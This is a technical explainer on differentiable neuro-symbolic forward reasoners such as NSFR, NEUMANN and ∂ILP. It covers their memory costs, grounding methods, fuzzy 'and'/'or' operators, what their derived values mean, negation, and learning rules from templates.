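Some facts get no useful gradient. The derivative for shape(obj1,square) is practically zero because the circle assignment dominates the soft-or. If the two objects were really squares that the detector had mistaken for circles, the label would still be correct, and this calculation would give the detector almost no signal to correct the shapes.

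Training also cannot add rule instances that are missing from the tensor. Instances are missing if the user forgets a rule, omits a colour or reserves space for too few objects. Listing every possible instance would prevent these omissions, but the list can become very long.

### The cost of listing everything

If a rule names k different objects and the image has n, the number of assignments is

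$$n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times (n-k+1)$$

The kp rule names two different objects, so it has 72 assignments when there are nine objects. A rule that names five different objects has 120 assignments when there are five objects, and one that names nine has 362,880 when there are nine.

One of NSFR's rules refers to five objects. It recognizes the "online/pair" pattern, in which the five objects lie in a row and two of them, O1 and O2, have the same shape and colour.

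Much of this work is repetition. Once O1 and O2 are fixed, the other three objects can fill the remaining places in six orders, all of which describe the same situation. The order of O1 and O2 doesn't matter either, so the 120 assignments include only ten different cases.

Splitting a rule into smaller ones can reduce the number of assignments. Shindo and colleagues expressed the nine-object pattern of three red, three blue and three yellow objects with four rules. If each colour has its own rule and the fourth joins them, each colour rule names only three objects and has 504 assignments. The user has to find such a division by hand, and not every pattern has one. For example, whether seven objects lie on one line depends on all seven at once.

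The shape of the index tensor further increases memory use. The tensor has S × L entries for every fact under every rule, although most rules cannot derive most facts. The two-circle example has 2 rules, 13 facts, 2 assignments and 4 conditions, so its tensor has 208 entries. Only 16 of them refer to a condition of a rule instance, and the rest are filler. Memory use also grows with batch size, because the step fetches a separate set of values for each image.

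### NEUMANN's graph

NEUMANN avoids the filler by storing the rule instances as a graph, with one node for each possible fact and one for each rule instance. Shindo and colleagues call the second kind conjunction nodes because each stands for all of a rule instance's conditions joined by "and". An edge runs from each condition to the conjunction node, and another runs from that node to the conclusion. The graph has no edge from a rule instance to a fact it cannot derive.

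A derivation step consists of two rounds of message passing. First, the facts send their values along the edges to the conjunction nodes. Each conjunction node multiplies the values it receives and combines the product with its own previous value by soft-or. Then the conjunction nodes send their results, multiplied by the rule weights, to the facts that the rules conclude. Each fact combines everything it receives with its previous value, again by soft-or.

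In the two-circle example, the first round of step 1 gives the circle nodes 0.72, and the second round passes this value to same_shape_pair. In step 2, the two nodes for kp(img) each compute 0.648, and kp(img) again receives about 0.655.

The memory needed follows from counting. Let |G| be the number of facts and |C*| the number of rule instances, and suppose that no rule has more than n conditions. There are |G| fact nodes and |C*| conjunction nodes. Each conjunction node has at most n incoming edges and one outgoing edge. The total is therefore at most

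$$|G| + |C^*| + |C^*|\,(n+1)$$

The length of the longest rule does not depend on the number of objects, so n counts as a constant, and memory grows in proportion to |G| + |C*|. Shindo and colleagues describe the earlier tensor as a table with a cell for every combination of a fact and a rule instance, which gives |G| × |C*|. This simplifies NSFR's four-dimensional layout, but the growth has the same cause, which is that the tensor has entries for facts that a rule cannot derive. The two-circle example needs 12 fact nodes (including one for true), 6 conjunction nodes and 22 edges, for a total of 40 items, compared with 208 entries in the tensor.

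Shindo and colleagues checked that the graph computes the same thing as the tensor by running NEUMANN, which uses the graph, and αILP, which uses the tensor, on two small problems without images. The first was the even-number program from the first section. After five steps, both systems gave values close to 1 to the even numbers up to 10 and derived no odd ones. The second was to find which points of a graph lie on a cycle, using two rules with weights of 0.51 and 0.54. The two systems' values were almost the same at every step on this problem too.

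They then compared memory use on five Kandinsky patterns:

| Pattern | Tensor size | Graph size | Graph as a share of tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects close together | 1,548 | 1,173 | 75.8% |
| Two pairs with the same shape | 56,064 | 6,957 | 12.4% |
| Red triangle close to a different object | 130,410 | 4,079 | 3.1% |
| Five objects in a row, with a matching pair | 498,960 | 15,637 | 3.1% |
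| Seven objects in a row | out of memory | 55,632 | not available |

The paper gives no unit for the tensor sizes, but they match the number of entries in the index tensor. The first pattern has one rule with three conditions, and its four objects give 12 assignments and 43 facts, so the tensor has 1 × 43 × 12 × 3 = 1,548 entries. The second pattern has four rules, 73 facts, 24 assignments and up to eight conditions, so its tensor has 4 × 73 × 24 × 8 = 56,064 entries.

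The graph sizes are harder to interpret. Counting the nodes and edges for the first pattern gives only about 100, far fewer than the reported 1,173, so that figure probably includes other data. The percentages may therefore compare two different kinds of count, and they do not translate directly into bytes. Still, the tensor grows much faster than the graph as the rules involve more objects.

The last row shows why. Seven objects can fill seven places in 5,040 orders. Each order is a separate assignment and gives a separate fact for the relation "in a row". With eight conditions in the rule, the tensor would have about 205 million entries, about 400 times as many as for five objects. Fetching one four-byte number per entry would take 0.8 gigabytes of memory per image, before any intermediate results, on a GPU with 40 gigabytes. NEUMANN classified all the test images of this pattern correctly.

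The tensor is hard to split across several GPUs. Each part would lack some of the facts and rules, so its conclusions would be incomplete unless the parts exchanged data throughout the calculation.

The difference is larger when rules handle lists. In a task called Behind-the-Scenes, the system sees a scene and answers questions such as what colour the second object from the left would be if someone removed the grey one. There are at most three objects per scene, but the rules describe lists of objects and colours and what happens when one deletes, adds, reverses or sorts their elements. Shindo and colleagues report these numbers of facts and rule instances, with the Kandinsky figures averaged over the first four patterns:

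| Task | Facts | Rule instances | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kandinsky patterns | 131 | 288 | 419 | 37,728 |
| CLEVR-Hans | 165 | 90 | 255 | 14,850 |
| Behind-the-Scenes | 149,162 | 1,103,954 | 1.25 million | 165 billion |

αILP ran out of memory on all four types of question, while NEUMANN answered between 98.3% and 99.0% of them correctly. For the simpler image tasks, either method fits easily on a GPU. NEUMANN's advantage becomes decisive only with many-object relations or lists.

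NEUMANN's graph removes the multiplication by the number of facts, but the number of rule instances still grows as fast as before. With nine objects, a rule whose nine variables must all refer to different objects still needs 362,880 conjunction nodes, one for each assignment of objects to variables.

*REASON* (2026) also represents the reasoning as a graph, but prunes it. It reduced memory use with comparable accuracy on six neuro-symbolic systems, including the geometry prover AlphaGeometry. None of the six is a forward reasoner of the kind described here, so the savings may not carry over.

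### Listing fewer rule instances

The other way to save memory is to leave out rule instances that are unlikely to matter. According to *From Statistical Relational to Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2020), systems that list rule instances usually try to keep only those relevant to the task. *Grounding Methods for Neural-Symbolic AI* (Castellano Ontiveros, Giannini and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of methods for choosing these instances, with two settings. The methods work backward from a question, as in backward chaining, but stop early.

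The width setting limits how many conditions of a rule instance may be missing from the known facts. Each missing condition becomes a new question. The depth setting limits how many levels of rules a proof may use. If a condition remains unproved at the end, the method can either discard the proof or keep it and use a network's score for the missing fact.

The graph with edges from a to b, b to c and c to a shows the effect. With three points, the two rules for connected have 36 instances in total. Suppose the question is connected(a,c), and the method uses width 1 and depth 2 and discards unfinished proofs. It keeps only two instances:

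```
connected(a,c) ← edge(a,b), connected(b,c)
connected(b,c) ← edge(b,c)
```

The first has one missing condition, which the second proves. For the question connected(a,a), the method finds no proof with the same settings, because the route from a back to itself takes three levels. With width 0 and depth 1, it finds only single-edge connections.

Several existing systems correspond to particular settings:

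| Method | Width | Depth | Unproved facts | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full backward chaining | unlimited | unlimited | discard the proof | DeepProbLog |
| Known conditions only | 0 | 1 | discard the proof | ExpressGNN, RNNLogic |
| Full grounding | unlimited | 1 | use their scores | Logic Tensor Networks, Markov logic networks |

Raising either setting can add proofs but never remove them, since any proof that satisfies the tighter limit also satisfies the looser one. But it can require much more computation. For a rule that links two things through a chain of intermediate ones, each additional unknown link can multiply the number of instances by the number of things in the data, and each level of depth can repeat that multiplication. With 40,000 things, one unknown link and two levels, there can be up to 1.6 billion instances.

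Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues also argue that a larger graph can make predictions worse. They use a theorem on graph neural networks to derive an upper limit on the error on new data, and this limit rises in proportion to the size of the graph. The argument is only suggestive, because the actual error need not rise with the limit. Their experiments offer some support, since full grounding gave smaller average gains than the selective methods on a small dataset of country locations.

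### Results on knowledge graphs

The experiments use knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts such as "France is located in Europe". Some facts are hidden, and the system ranks candidates for the missing entry. The baseline, ComplEx, learns a vector for each thing and relation and scores facts without using rules. Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues add three reasoners to it. SBR is the most similar to the derivation step above because it combines a rule's conditions with a fuzzy "and" and takes the maximum over rule instances. DCR learns which conditions of a rule to use, and R2N passes vectors between facts instead of single values.

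The limits of shallow grounding are clearest on three versions of the countries data, with questions that need one, two or three applications of a rule. Depth 1 was enough for the first version, and the second needed depth 2 or 3. On the third version, only depth 3 gave high scores with every reasoner.

Depth mattered less on larger datasets. The table gives the training time and the mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the correct answer always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. Kinship describes family relations among 104 people, and WN18RR contains relations between 40,943 word meanings.

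| Dataset | Reasoner | Width 0, depth 1 | Width 1, depth 2 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | DCR | 90.1 | 90.1 | 4.6 and 4.5 hours |
| Kinship | R2N | 94.0 | 91.8 | 2.7 and 13.6 hours |
| Kinship | SBR | 86.9 | 87.7 | 2.5 and 12.0 hours |
| WN18RR | DCR | 44.2 | 45.6 | 7.3 and 20.7 hours |
| WN18RR | R2N | 44.2 | 44.1 | 5.7 and 20.1 hours |
| WN18RR | SBR | 44.0 | 44.7 | 6.1 and 18.8 hours |

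ComplEx alone scored 85.9 on Kinship after 13 minutes of training and 42.7 on WN18RR after 18 minutes. The shallow setting therefore provided most of the benefit of the rules. Going deeper changed the score by −2.2 to +1.4 points, and in five of the six cases training took about three to five times as long. Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues mention averaging over several runs only for the countries data, so differences of a point or less on the other datasets could be due to chance. Full grounding was not feasible on Kinship or WN18RR.

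Only the shallow setting was practical on FB15k-237, which has about 310,000 facts and 500 rules. R2N still scored 34.7, compared with 25.9 for ComplEx, so a shallow list of rule instances can be very useful.

These results may not carry over to images. ComplEx can score any fact directly, so the system loses some evidence when a proof is missing but can still give an answer. NSFR has no separate score for kp(img), so the atom's value stays close to 0 if the grounding method leaves out the instances that lead to it.

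The second problem is deciding what counts as known. A knowledge graph lists facts that the system can take as given. In an image, shape(obj1,circle) and closeby(obj1,obj2) have only degrees of truth, so width 0 would reject every instance of the rules for kp. Treating all facts above a certain value as known would bring back the threshold that the derivation step was designed to avoid. If closeby(obj1,obj2) wrongly fell below that threshold, the method would discard the rule instance, and no gradient could flow through it to correct the mistake.

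## What the derived numbers mean

NSFR gives the image of the two circles a value of 0.655 for kp(img). If this is a probability, about 65.5% of the images that get this value should fit the pattern. If it is a degree of truth, the image fits the pattern moderately well, just as two objects can be moderately close. It may also be only a score for separating images that fit from images that don't.

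Shindo and colleagues call the values probabilities, as do Evans and Grefenstette. Evans and Grefenstette add in a footnote that the values in ∂ILP are not fuzzy degrees of truth, but they later describe the values of a rule's conditions as fuzzy truth values. Neither paper includes a test of whether the numbers behave like probabilities. Such a test would group images by their value and count how many in each group fit the pattern. Classification accuracy can't replace this test because it depends only on which side of a cut-off each value falls.

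The values of the starting facts can mean different things. The 0.9 for shape(obj1,circle) reflects the detector's uncertainty about an object that has one definite shape, while the 0.9 for closeby(obj1,obj2) may reflect the vagueness of "close", even when the detected positions are exact. The kp rule multiplies them as if they were the same kind of number. Even if every starting value were a correct probability, a derived value would be correct only if the operators for "and" and "or" matched the way the facts are related.

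### Three versions of "and"

A graded "and" should not depend on the order or grouping of its inputs. Raising an input should never lower the result, and combining x with 1 should give x. Logicians call a function with these properties a t-norm. Evans and Grefenstette tried three:

| "And" | Formula | 0.9 and 0.8 | Derivative for x | Gives the correct probability if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | xy | 0.72 | y | the facts are independent |
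| Gödel | min(x, y) | 0.80 | 1 if x is the smaller, 0 if it is the larger | the less likely fact never holds without the other |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, x + y − 1) | 0.70 | 1 if x + y > 1, 0 if x + y < 1 | the facts coincide as rarely as possible |

All three agree with ordinary logic when the inputs are 0 or 1, but they can differ widely in between. A rule with ten conditions at 0.9 each gets 0.35 from the product, 0.9 from Gödel's version and 0 from Łukasiewicz's.

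Repeating a partly true condition lowers the product, which is awkward for degrees of truth. If "close" holds to degree 0.5 for two objects, "close and close" should also hold to degree 0.5, but the product gives 0.25. Gödel's version gives 0.5, but it also gives 0.5 when a rule's conditions have the values 0.5 and 1, so the result is the same whether one condition or both are only half true.

The derivatives determine what the system can learn. With the product, the derivative for each condition is the product of all the others, so every condition gets some gradient unless another is 0. In a long rule this gradient can be tiny. With ten conditions at 0.5, each derivative is 0.5⁹, or about 0.002. Łukasiewicz's version passes no gradient if the two inputs add up to less than 1, which is likely early in training, when most values are low.

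Gödel's version sends the whole gradient to the condition with the lowest value. *Noise to the Rescue* (Daniele and van Krieken, 2025) shows that backpropagation through minimum and maximum is equivalent to a local search for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such a search can get stuck where no small change helps, and the paper uses noise to escape.

### Three versions of "or"

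| "Or" | Formula | Derivative for x | Gives the correct probability if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | max(x, y) | 1 if x is the larger, 0 if it is the smaller | the less likely fact never holds without the other |
| Probabilistic sum | x + y − xy | 1 − y | the facts are independent |
| Soft-or | γ log(e^(x/γ) + e^(y/γ)) | e^(x/γ) / (e^(x/γ) + e^(y/γ)) | it approximates the maximum |

None of these fits two facts that exclude each other, such as "both objects are circles" and "both objects are squares". The probability that one or the other is true is then x + y.

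Shindo and colleagues chose soft-or because taking the maximum repeatedly can block gradients. But at their setting of γ = 0.01, soft-or avoids this only when the inputs are nearly equal. If two inputs differ by 0.02, the larger gets 88% of the gradient and the smaller 12%. If they differ by 0.1, the smaller gets less than 0.01%. A larger γ would spread the gradient more evenly, but the result would be further from the maximum.

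### Which operators helped ∂ILP learn

∂ILP multiplies the values of a rule's conditions and takes the maximum over the ways of deriving a fact within one step. It then uses the probabilistic sum to combine the result with the value from the previous step. Evans and Grefenstette compared this design with three variants. One replaced the product with Gödel's "and", another replaced it with Łukasiewicz's "and", and the third replaced the probabilistic sum between steps with the maximum.

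Each variant had to learn rules for 20 small tasks about numbers, lists, families and graphs, with 200 random starts per task. A run succeeded if its mean squared error on unseen examples was below 0.0001. The table gives the percentage of successful runs on six tasks and the average over all 20:

| Task | ∂ILP | Gödel "and" | Łukasiewicz "and" | Maximum between steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd numbers | 100 | 44 | 52 | 34 |
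| Fizz (multiples of three) | 10 | 1.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Buzz (multiples of five) | 14 | 35 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Length of a list | 92.5 | 59 | 6 | 82 |
| Grandparent | 96.5 | 61 | 0 | 96.5 |
| Points on a cycle | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Average of all 20 tasks | 83.6 | 73.9 | 46.2 | 76.9 |

On eight of the tasks, all four variants succeeded in every run. Seven of those eight require rules for only one predicate, whereas each of the other twelve also requires at least one helper predicate. This makes sense because the background facts are exactly true or false, and the operators agree on those values. A helper predicate has values between true and false while ∂ILP is still choosing its rules, and the operators differ on those.

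The cycle task shows how this can make Łukasiewicz's version fail. In one solution that ∂ILP found, a rule joins two connections into a longer one, so both of its conditions use a predicate that is still being learned. If both conditions have the value 0.3, the product gives 0.09 and passes a gradient to each. Łukasiewicz's version gives 0 and passes no gradient.

The product did worse on Buzz, by 14% to 35%. That gap is too large to be chance with 200 runs each, although Evans and Grefenstette elsewhere give ∂ILP a 30% success rate on Buzz, which would make the gap much smaller. Their statement that the product consistently did better is true of the other tasks, apart from ties.

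The comparison is good evidence that the choice of operator affects learning, but it does little to explain what a value like 0.655 means, because every correct answer in these tasks is either 0 or 1.

### One pair counted twice

Different operators give different answers for the two circles. The values below, like the other worked values for "or" that follow, are consequences of the formulas and not experimental results:

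| "Or" | Calculation | kp(img) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.72 × 0.9 | 0.648 |
| Soft-or | 0.648 + 0.01 × log 2 | 0.655 |
| Exact probability | (0.72 + 0.02) × 0.9 | 0.666 |
| Probabilistic sum | 1 − (1 − 0.653)² | 0.880 |

The exact probability assumes that the detector's errors on the two objects are independent, that each object has exactly one shape, and that closeness is a single event for the pair. The objects are both circles with probability 0.72 and both squares with probability 0.02, so they have the same shape with probability 0.74.

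The maximum leaves out the chance that both are squares, so it is 0.018 too low. Soft-or leaves it out too, but adds 0.007 because the rule applies to the pair in both orders. These two errors partly cancel, so soft-or happens to come closer to the exact probability.

The probabilistic sum goes wrong because it treats the two orders as independent evidence, although they describe the same pair. It gives same_shape_pair a value of 0.72 + 0.02 − 0.72 × 0.02, or 0.726, and multiplying this by the closeness gives 0.653 for each order. It then combines these two values as if either order could succeed when the other failed.

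The problem gets worse with larger rules. In the pattern of five objects in a row, each matching pair appears in 12 of the 120 assignments. If all 12 have the value 0.3, the maximum is 0.3 and soft-or gives 0.325, but the probabilistic sum gives 0.986.

The maximum, by contrast, underestimates the probability that a pattern is present when an image contains several real alternatives. Suppose six objects form three separate pairs, each with an independent probability of 0.3 of fitting the pattern. The probability that at least one pair fits is 0.657, but the maximum is only 0.3. An image with a single candidate pair at 0.6 would rank above this one by the maximum, even though it is less likely to contain the pattern. The choice of operator therefore matters even if the values are used only as scores, because it can change the ranking.

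*SoftReason* avoids inflation from duplicates by averaging. AbdAlmageed combines the values p₁ to pₘ, one for each thing that could link the two ends of a rule, as

$$1 - \Big(\prod_{z=1}^{m} (1 - p_z)\Big)^{1/m}$$

Twelve copies of 0.3 then give 0.3. But the average also weakens a single good derivation. If one of ten candidates has the value 0.9 and the rest have 0, the result is 0.21, although one good derivation is enough to make the conclusion true.

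### Counting the same derivation at every step

Each step derives earlier conclusions again, which raises their values slightly with soft-or but much more with the probabilistic sum. Suppose a rule keeps deriving a fact with the value 0.5:

| Step | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.5 − 0 × 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 + 0.5 − 0.75 × 0.5 | 0.875 |

After t steps, a fact derived with probability p has the value 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ, which approaches 1 as t grows for any p above 0. Even a fact derived with probability 0.01 reaches 0.63 after 100 steps.

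Errors also pass from one rule to the next. With ∂ILP's operators, kp(img) is 0.648 after two steps. By then same_shape_pair has risen from 0.72 to 0.92, so a third step raises kp(img) to 0.94 without any new evidence from the image. The result therefore depends on how many steps the user chooses.

This is harmless when every value is 0 or 1, as in ∂ILP's symbolic tasks once it has found exact rules, but it matters when the facts come from a neural network. AbdAlmageed still combines steps with the probabilistic sum and calls the results approximate probabilities. Soft-or is much safer here, since a third step raises kp(img) only to about 0.665.

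### The error of soft-or

Soft-or has an error of its own, which grows with the number of inputs. If all n inputs are 0, each term of the sum is e⁰ = 1, so

$$\operatorname{softor}^{\gamma}(0, \dots, 0) = \gamma \log n$$

With γ = 0.01, 120 false inputs give 0.048, and the 362,880 assignments of nine objects to nine variables would give 0.128. In general, the result for n inputs, before any rescaling, lies between the largest input m and m + γ log n.

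In NSFR, n depends on the largest rule in the program. Smaller rules are padded with filler entries, each of which adds e⁰ = 1 to the sum, just as a real assignment with the value 0 does. So if the largest rule has 120 assignments, even a rule with a single assignment gives an unsupported conclusion a value of 0.048.

An error of this size rarely changes a label at a cut-off of 0.5. It matters if someone reads the value as a probability, because an image with no sign of the pattern then seems to have a 5% or 13% chance of fitting it. Reducing γ reduces the error in proportion, but also brings soft-or's gradient even closer to that of the maximum.

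### Values that depend on other images

When a soft-or result exceeds 1, NSFR divides by the largest result, but Shindo and colleagues' formula does not specify which results it compares. The released code for αILP takes one maximum over the whole array. *Source code for src.eval_clause_infer* shows that the program uses soft-or at every step to merge the old and new valuations of a whole batch, so the divisor can come from a different fact or even a different image.

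The two-circle image ends up with 0.646 instead of 0.655 if it shares a batch with an image in which the detector is completely certain of two close circles, even though nothing in the two-circle image has changed. In the second derivation step, the other image's two assignments for kp both have the value 1, and their soft-or is 1.007. The program divides the array by 1.007, which lowers the values of both images. It then merges the other image's same_shape_pair value of 1 with an equal new value, which causes another division by 1.007.

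The effect is small, but it means the number can't be treated as a property of one image. It also sends a little gradient from one image's loss to another image's facts. Processing images one at a time would prevent this, although facts within the same image would still affect one another. Capping each result at 1 would keep the values separate but block the gradient for any result above 1.

### Exact probabilities and their cost

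In a probabilistic logic program, the number derived for a conclusion is its probability. In ProbLog, on which DeepProbLog builds, each starting fact is true or false independently with a given probability. A possible world is one assignment of true or false to every starting fact, and within each world the rules work as in ordinary logic. *Soft-Unification in Deep Probabilistic Logic*, by Maene and De Raedt, describes the probability of a conclusion as the total probability of the worlds in which it holds.

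The two-circle example has eight worlds if each object's shape counts as one choice between circle and square. The pattern holds in two of them. The world with two circles close together has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648, and the one with two squares close together has probability 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.018, for a total of 0.666. The order of the objects makes no difference, because each world where the pattern holds counts once, however many proofs it has.

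The result depends on the assumptions behind it. If the user entered closeby(obj1,obj2) and closeby(obj2,obj1) as independent facts, the same method would give 0.733, because the pair would have two chances to be close. Exact inference also cannot correct an overconfident detector or turn vagueness about what counts as close into uncertainty about an event.

Maene and De Raedt study a related problem, in which a system matches names by learned similarity rather than exact identity. They want proofs without redundancy, well-defined proof scores, and gradients that reach more than a few inputs. These goals are hard to meet together in forward reasoning. Combining derivations by taking the maximum avoids redundancy but limits the gradient to one derivation, while the probabilistic sum spreads the gradient but counts duplicates as new evidence.

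Exact inference can meet all three goals, but it can be very slow. Nine objects give 36 closeness facts, which alone allow 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, worlds. DeepProbLog avoids going through them one by one by collecting the proofs of a conclusion and compiling them into a circuit that computes the probability and its gradient. But the circuit can still grow exponentially when proofs share many facts. *DeepStochLog* instead uses rules based on a probabilistic grammar, and its experiments show that inference and learning scale much better than in neural probabilistic logic programs.

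Scallop, a programming language by Li, Huang and colleagues, can limit the computation by keeping only the k most probable proofs of each fact. For the two circles, k = 1 keeps the circle proof and gives 0.648, the same as the maximum, and the discarded square proof gets no gradient. With k = 2, Scallop keeps both proofs and gives 0.666 if the program treats the shapes as mutually exclusive. Each proof records the starting facts it uses, so Scallop can detect when two proofs overlap. NSFR passes on only a number for each fact, so it cannot distinguish a duplicate from an independent derivation.

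### What a differentiable reasoner can reproduce exactly

A more modest aim is to get the true-or-false conclusions right and ignore the values in between. Mejri (2026) proves in *Differentiable Horn Programs* that a differentiable operator can get these conclusions right for any finite set of if-then rules without variables or negation. The proof covers rules with variables only after their instances have been listed.

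Mejri's operator adds a rule's conditions instead of multiplying them. A sharp sigmoid then compares the total with the number of conditions minus one half. For two conditions the threshold is 1.5, so two true conditions pass it and one does not. Further sigmoids decide whether the conclusion has enough support, and the update can only raise a fact's value:

$$s_i^{(t+1)} = s_i^{(t)} + \big(1 - s_i^{(t)}\big)\, g_i\, \Gamma_i$$

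s is the value of fact i, and g and Γ are sigmoids of the total support for that fact. The theorem gives explicit parameters for every such program. If the starting facts are exactly true or false, the facts with values above 0.5 are the ones that forward chaining would derive. This holds from the step that completes the longest derivation until a later limit.

The limit exists because a sigmoid is never exactly 0. The value of every false fact rises slightly at each step, and in general all values eventually approach 1. By Mejri's calculation, the window lasts at least 99 steps when up to 100 rules share a conclusion, and more than 100,000 steps when at most ten do. Its exact length is doubtful, because the proof treats log 2, about 0.69, as less than 0.5. Also, a rule with one true and one false condition would reach its threshold of 1.5 when the false condition's value rose to 0.5. The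 window seems long enough in practice. Mejri tested the operator on 2,000 sets of starting facts, in programs with up to 504 facts and 648 rules, and it made no errors and needed at most 32 steps.

The theorem does not apply to NSFR, which uses different operators, and it does not cover graded starting facts. With Mejri's parameters, shape values of 0.9 and 0.8 add up to 1.7, which passes the threshold. The value of same_shape_pair would then be about 0.86 after one step and 0.98 after two, compared with an exact probability of 0.74. An operator that pushes values towards true or false loses the detector's uncertainty.

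The theorem also does not guarantee that training will find the right parameters. In Mejri's experiments, gradient descent ended far from the exact parameters, although the trained operator sometimes predicted well on cases unlike its training data.

### Why negation is hard

None of these forward reasoners allows "not" in a rule. With negation, a fact derived later could invalidate an earlier conclusion. Suppose NSFR had a rule for two close objects with different shapes, and computed "not" by subtracting a value from 1:

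```
mixed_pair(X,Y) ← closeby(X,Y), not same_shape_pair(X,Y)
```

At the start, same_shape_pair(obj1,obj2) has the value 0 because no rule has derived it yet, so the first step gives mixed_pair(obj1,obj2) the value 0.9 × (1 − 0) = 0.9. By the second step, same_shape_pair has risen to 0.72, and the rule gives 0.9 × (1 − 0.72) = 0.252. But soft-or combines this with the earlier 0.9, so the wrong value stays. The exact probability is 0.9 × 0.26 = 0.234.

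Negating a starting fact is easier, because its value is known before the first step. For derived facts, a common solution in logic programming is to work in stages, finishing all the rules for same_shape_pair before using any rule that contains its negation. This fails when facts depend on each other's negation. If p holds when q does not, and q holds when p does not, there is no correct order. Making either one true and the other false satisfies both rules.

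Shindo and colleagues avoid negation by using background facts about which attributes differ, so a rule can recognise two objects of different shapes without using "not". But the values for a relation and its opposite need not add up to 1. For the two circles, "same shape" gets 0.72 and "different shape" gets 0.18, which add up to 0.90. The exact probabilities are 0.74 and 0.26.

Such lists also cannot express absence. Suppose a set of rules without negation derives the statement "the image contains no triangle" for an image of two circles. If a triangle is added, the rules will still derive that statement, because the facts about the circles remain and an extra fact cannot cancel a conclusion. The rules could derive absence correctly only if the starting facts included a negative one, for example that every other slot is empty.

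## Learning the rules

The examples so far used hand-written rules. Inductive logic programming is the task of finding rules automatically. The user supplies background facts, positive examples and negative examples, and the system looks for rules that derive every positive example and no negative one. With images, each example is a labelled picture, and the fact to derive is kp(img).

Differentiable systems usually learn rules in two stages. They first generate a list of candidate rules, a discrete step that gradients cannot pass through. They then use gradient descent to adjust each candidate's rule weight, a number for how strongly it belongs to the program. Training cannot recover a rule that is missing from the list, so much of the difference between systems is in how they build the list.

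### Choosing rules with weights

Suppose an image fits a pattern if it contains a red object or a triangle. The correct program needs two rules, and the list has three candidates:

```
A: kp(X) ← in(O1,X), color(O1,red)
B: kp(X) ← in(O1,X), shape(O1,triangle)
C: kp(X) ← in(O1,X), color(O1,blue)
```

The user chooses the number of rules in the program, M, and the system creates M weight vectors, each with one number per candidate. Softmax turns the numbers in a vector into positive shares that add up to 1:

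$$\hat w_i = \frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_k e^{w_k}}$$

Shindo and colleagues illustrate this with three rules and two vectors. The table applies their shares to an image of a yellow triangle. Each vector's result is the average of the rules' values, weighted by the shares:

| | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the rule | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | |
| Shares in vector 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.645 |
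| Shares in vector 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.135 |

The value of kp(img) is the soft-or of the two results, 0.645. NEUMANN instead takes the soft-or of the shares first, which gives about 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, and then multiplies each rule's value by its combined share. Here that gives 0.63.

Training minimises the cross-entropy between the value p and the label y, which is 1 for a positive image and 0 for a negative one:

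$$L = -\,y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

For the yellow triangle, a positive example, the loss is 0.44. It would fall to 0.11 if p rose to 0.9.

Softmax makes the weights in a vector sum to 1, so raising one rule's weight lowers the others. This increases the vector's result only if the rule's value is above the vector's current weighted average. In vector 1, the derivative of the result is 0.18 for the weight of B, −0.06 for A and −0.12 for C, so training raises B's weight and lowers the other two. Soft-or passes nearly all of the gradient to the larger result, which for this image is vector 1's, so vector 2 gets almost none. Vector 2 learns from images that contain a red object but no triangle, where its result is the larger one.

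A single vector could not represent this pattern. If A and B each had a share of 0.5, an image with only one of the two properties would get a value of about 0.5 at most. But no constraint makes two vectors select different rules, so both can select the same one and omit another that the program needs.

∂ILP defines every learned predicate by exactly two rules and gives a weight to each pair of candidates. With 50 candidates, that is 2,500 weights, whereas three vectors with one weight per candidate need only 150. Evans and Grefenstette tried a separate vector for each rule to save memory, but this worked much worse. In their version of ∂ILP for structured examples such as lists and trees, Shindo and colleagues gave every vector a weight for each candidate and combined the results with soft-or. Their system learned correct programs, and on the task of joining two lists, a training step took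 0.09 seconds instead of 5.18.

The last step is to turn the weights into a program that a person can read. ∂ILP keeps every rule with a share above 0.1, a threshold that Evans and Grefenstette chose arbitrarily. αILP and NEUMANN take the candidate with the largest share in each vector. In vector 1, the threshold would keep both B and C, while taking the largest share would keep only B. The two methods agree when one share is close to 1, as it usually was after successful training in the experiments. If the shares stay spread out, the extracted program can give different answers from the weighted one.

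### Candidates from templates

∂ILP generates candidate rules from templates. A rule template specifies how many variables the body may contain beyond those in the head, and whether the body may use predicates that the system is learning. A program template lists the helper predicates, assigns rule templates to each predicate and sets the number of derivation steps.

∂ILP then generates every rule that fits, within some fixed restrictions. Each rule has exactly two conditions, no predicate has more than two arguments, and no rule contains a constant, such as the number 3. ∂ILP also discards any rule whose head contains a variable missing from the body or is identical to one of the conditions.

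One task is to learn which numbers are even. The background facts are zero(0) and the successor facts succ(0,1), succ(1,2) and so on up to 10, and the examples label each number from 0 to 10. ∂ILP can find this program:

```
even(X) ← zero(X)
even(X) ← even(Y), pred(Y,X)
pred(X,Y) ← succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y)
```

The template specified a helper predicate called pred with two arguments but did not define it. The learned rule makes pred(X,Y) true when Y is two more than X.

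The template allows one extra variable in the second rule for even and one in the rule for pred, and only the second rule for even may use learned predicates. All these restrictions together leave 3 candidates for the first rule for even, 56 for the second and 39 for the rule for pred, which makes 3 × 56 × 39 = 6,552 possible programs.

### How often ∂ILP finds the program

Gradient descent starts from random weights and can get stuck. Over 200 random starts, Evans and Grefenstette found that ∂ILP learned even numbers with this kind of helper in 48.5% of runs. It succeeded in every run on another version of the task, where the helper can stand for odd numbers. It learned Fizz, the multiples of three, in only 10% of runs. Fizz needs two helpers, one for "two more" and another that uses it to define "three more". Its training examples cover only 0 to 6.

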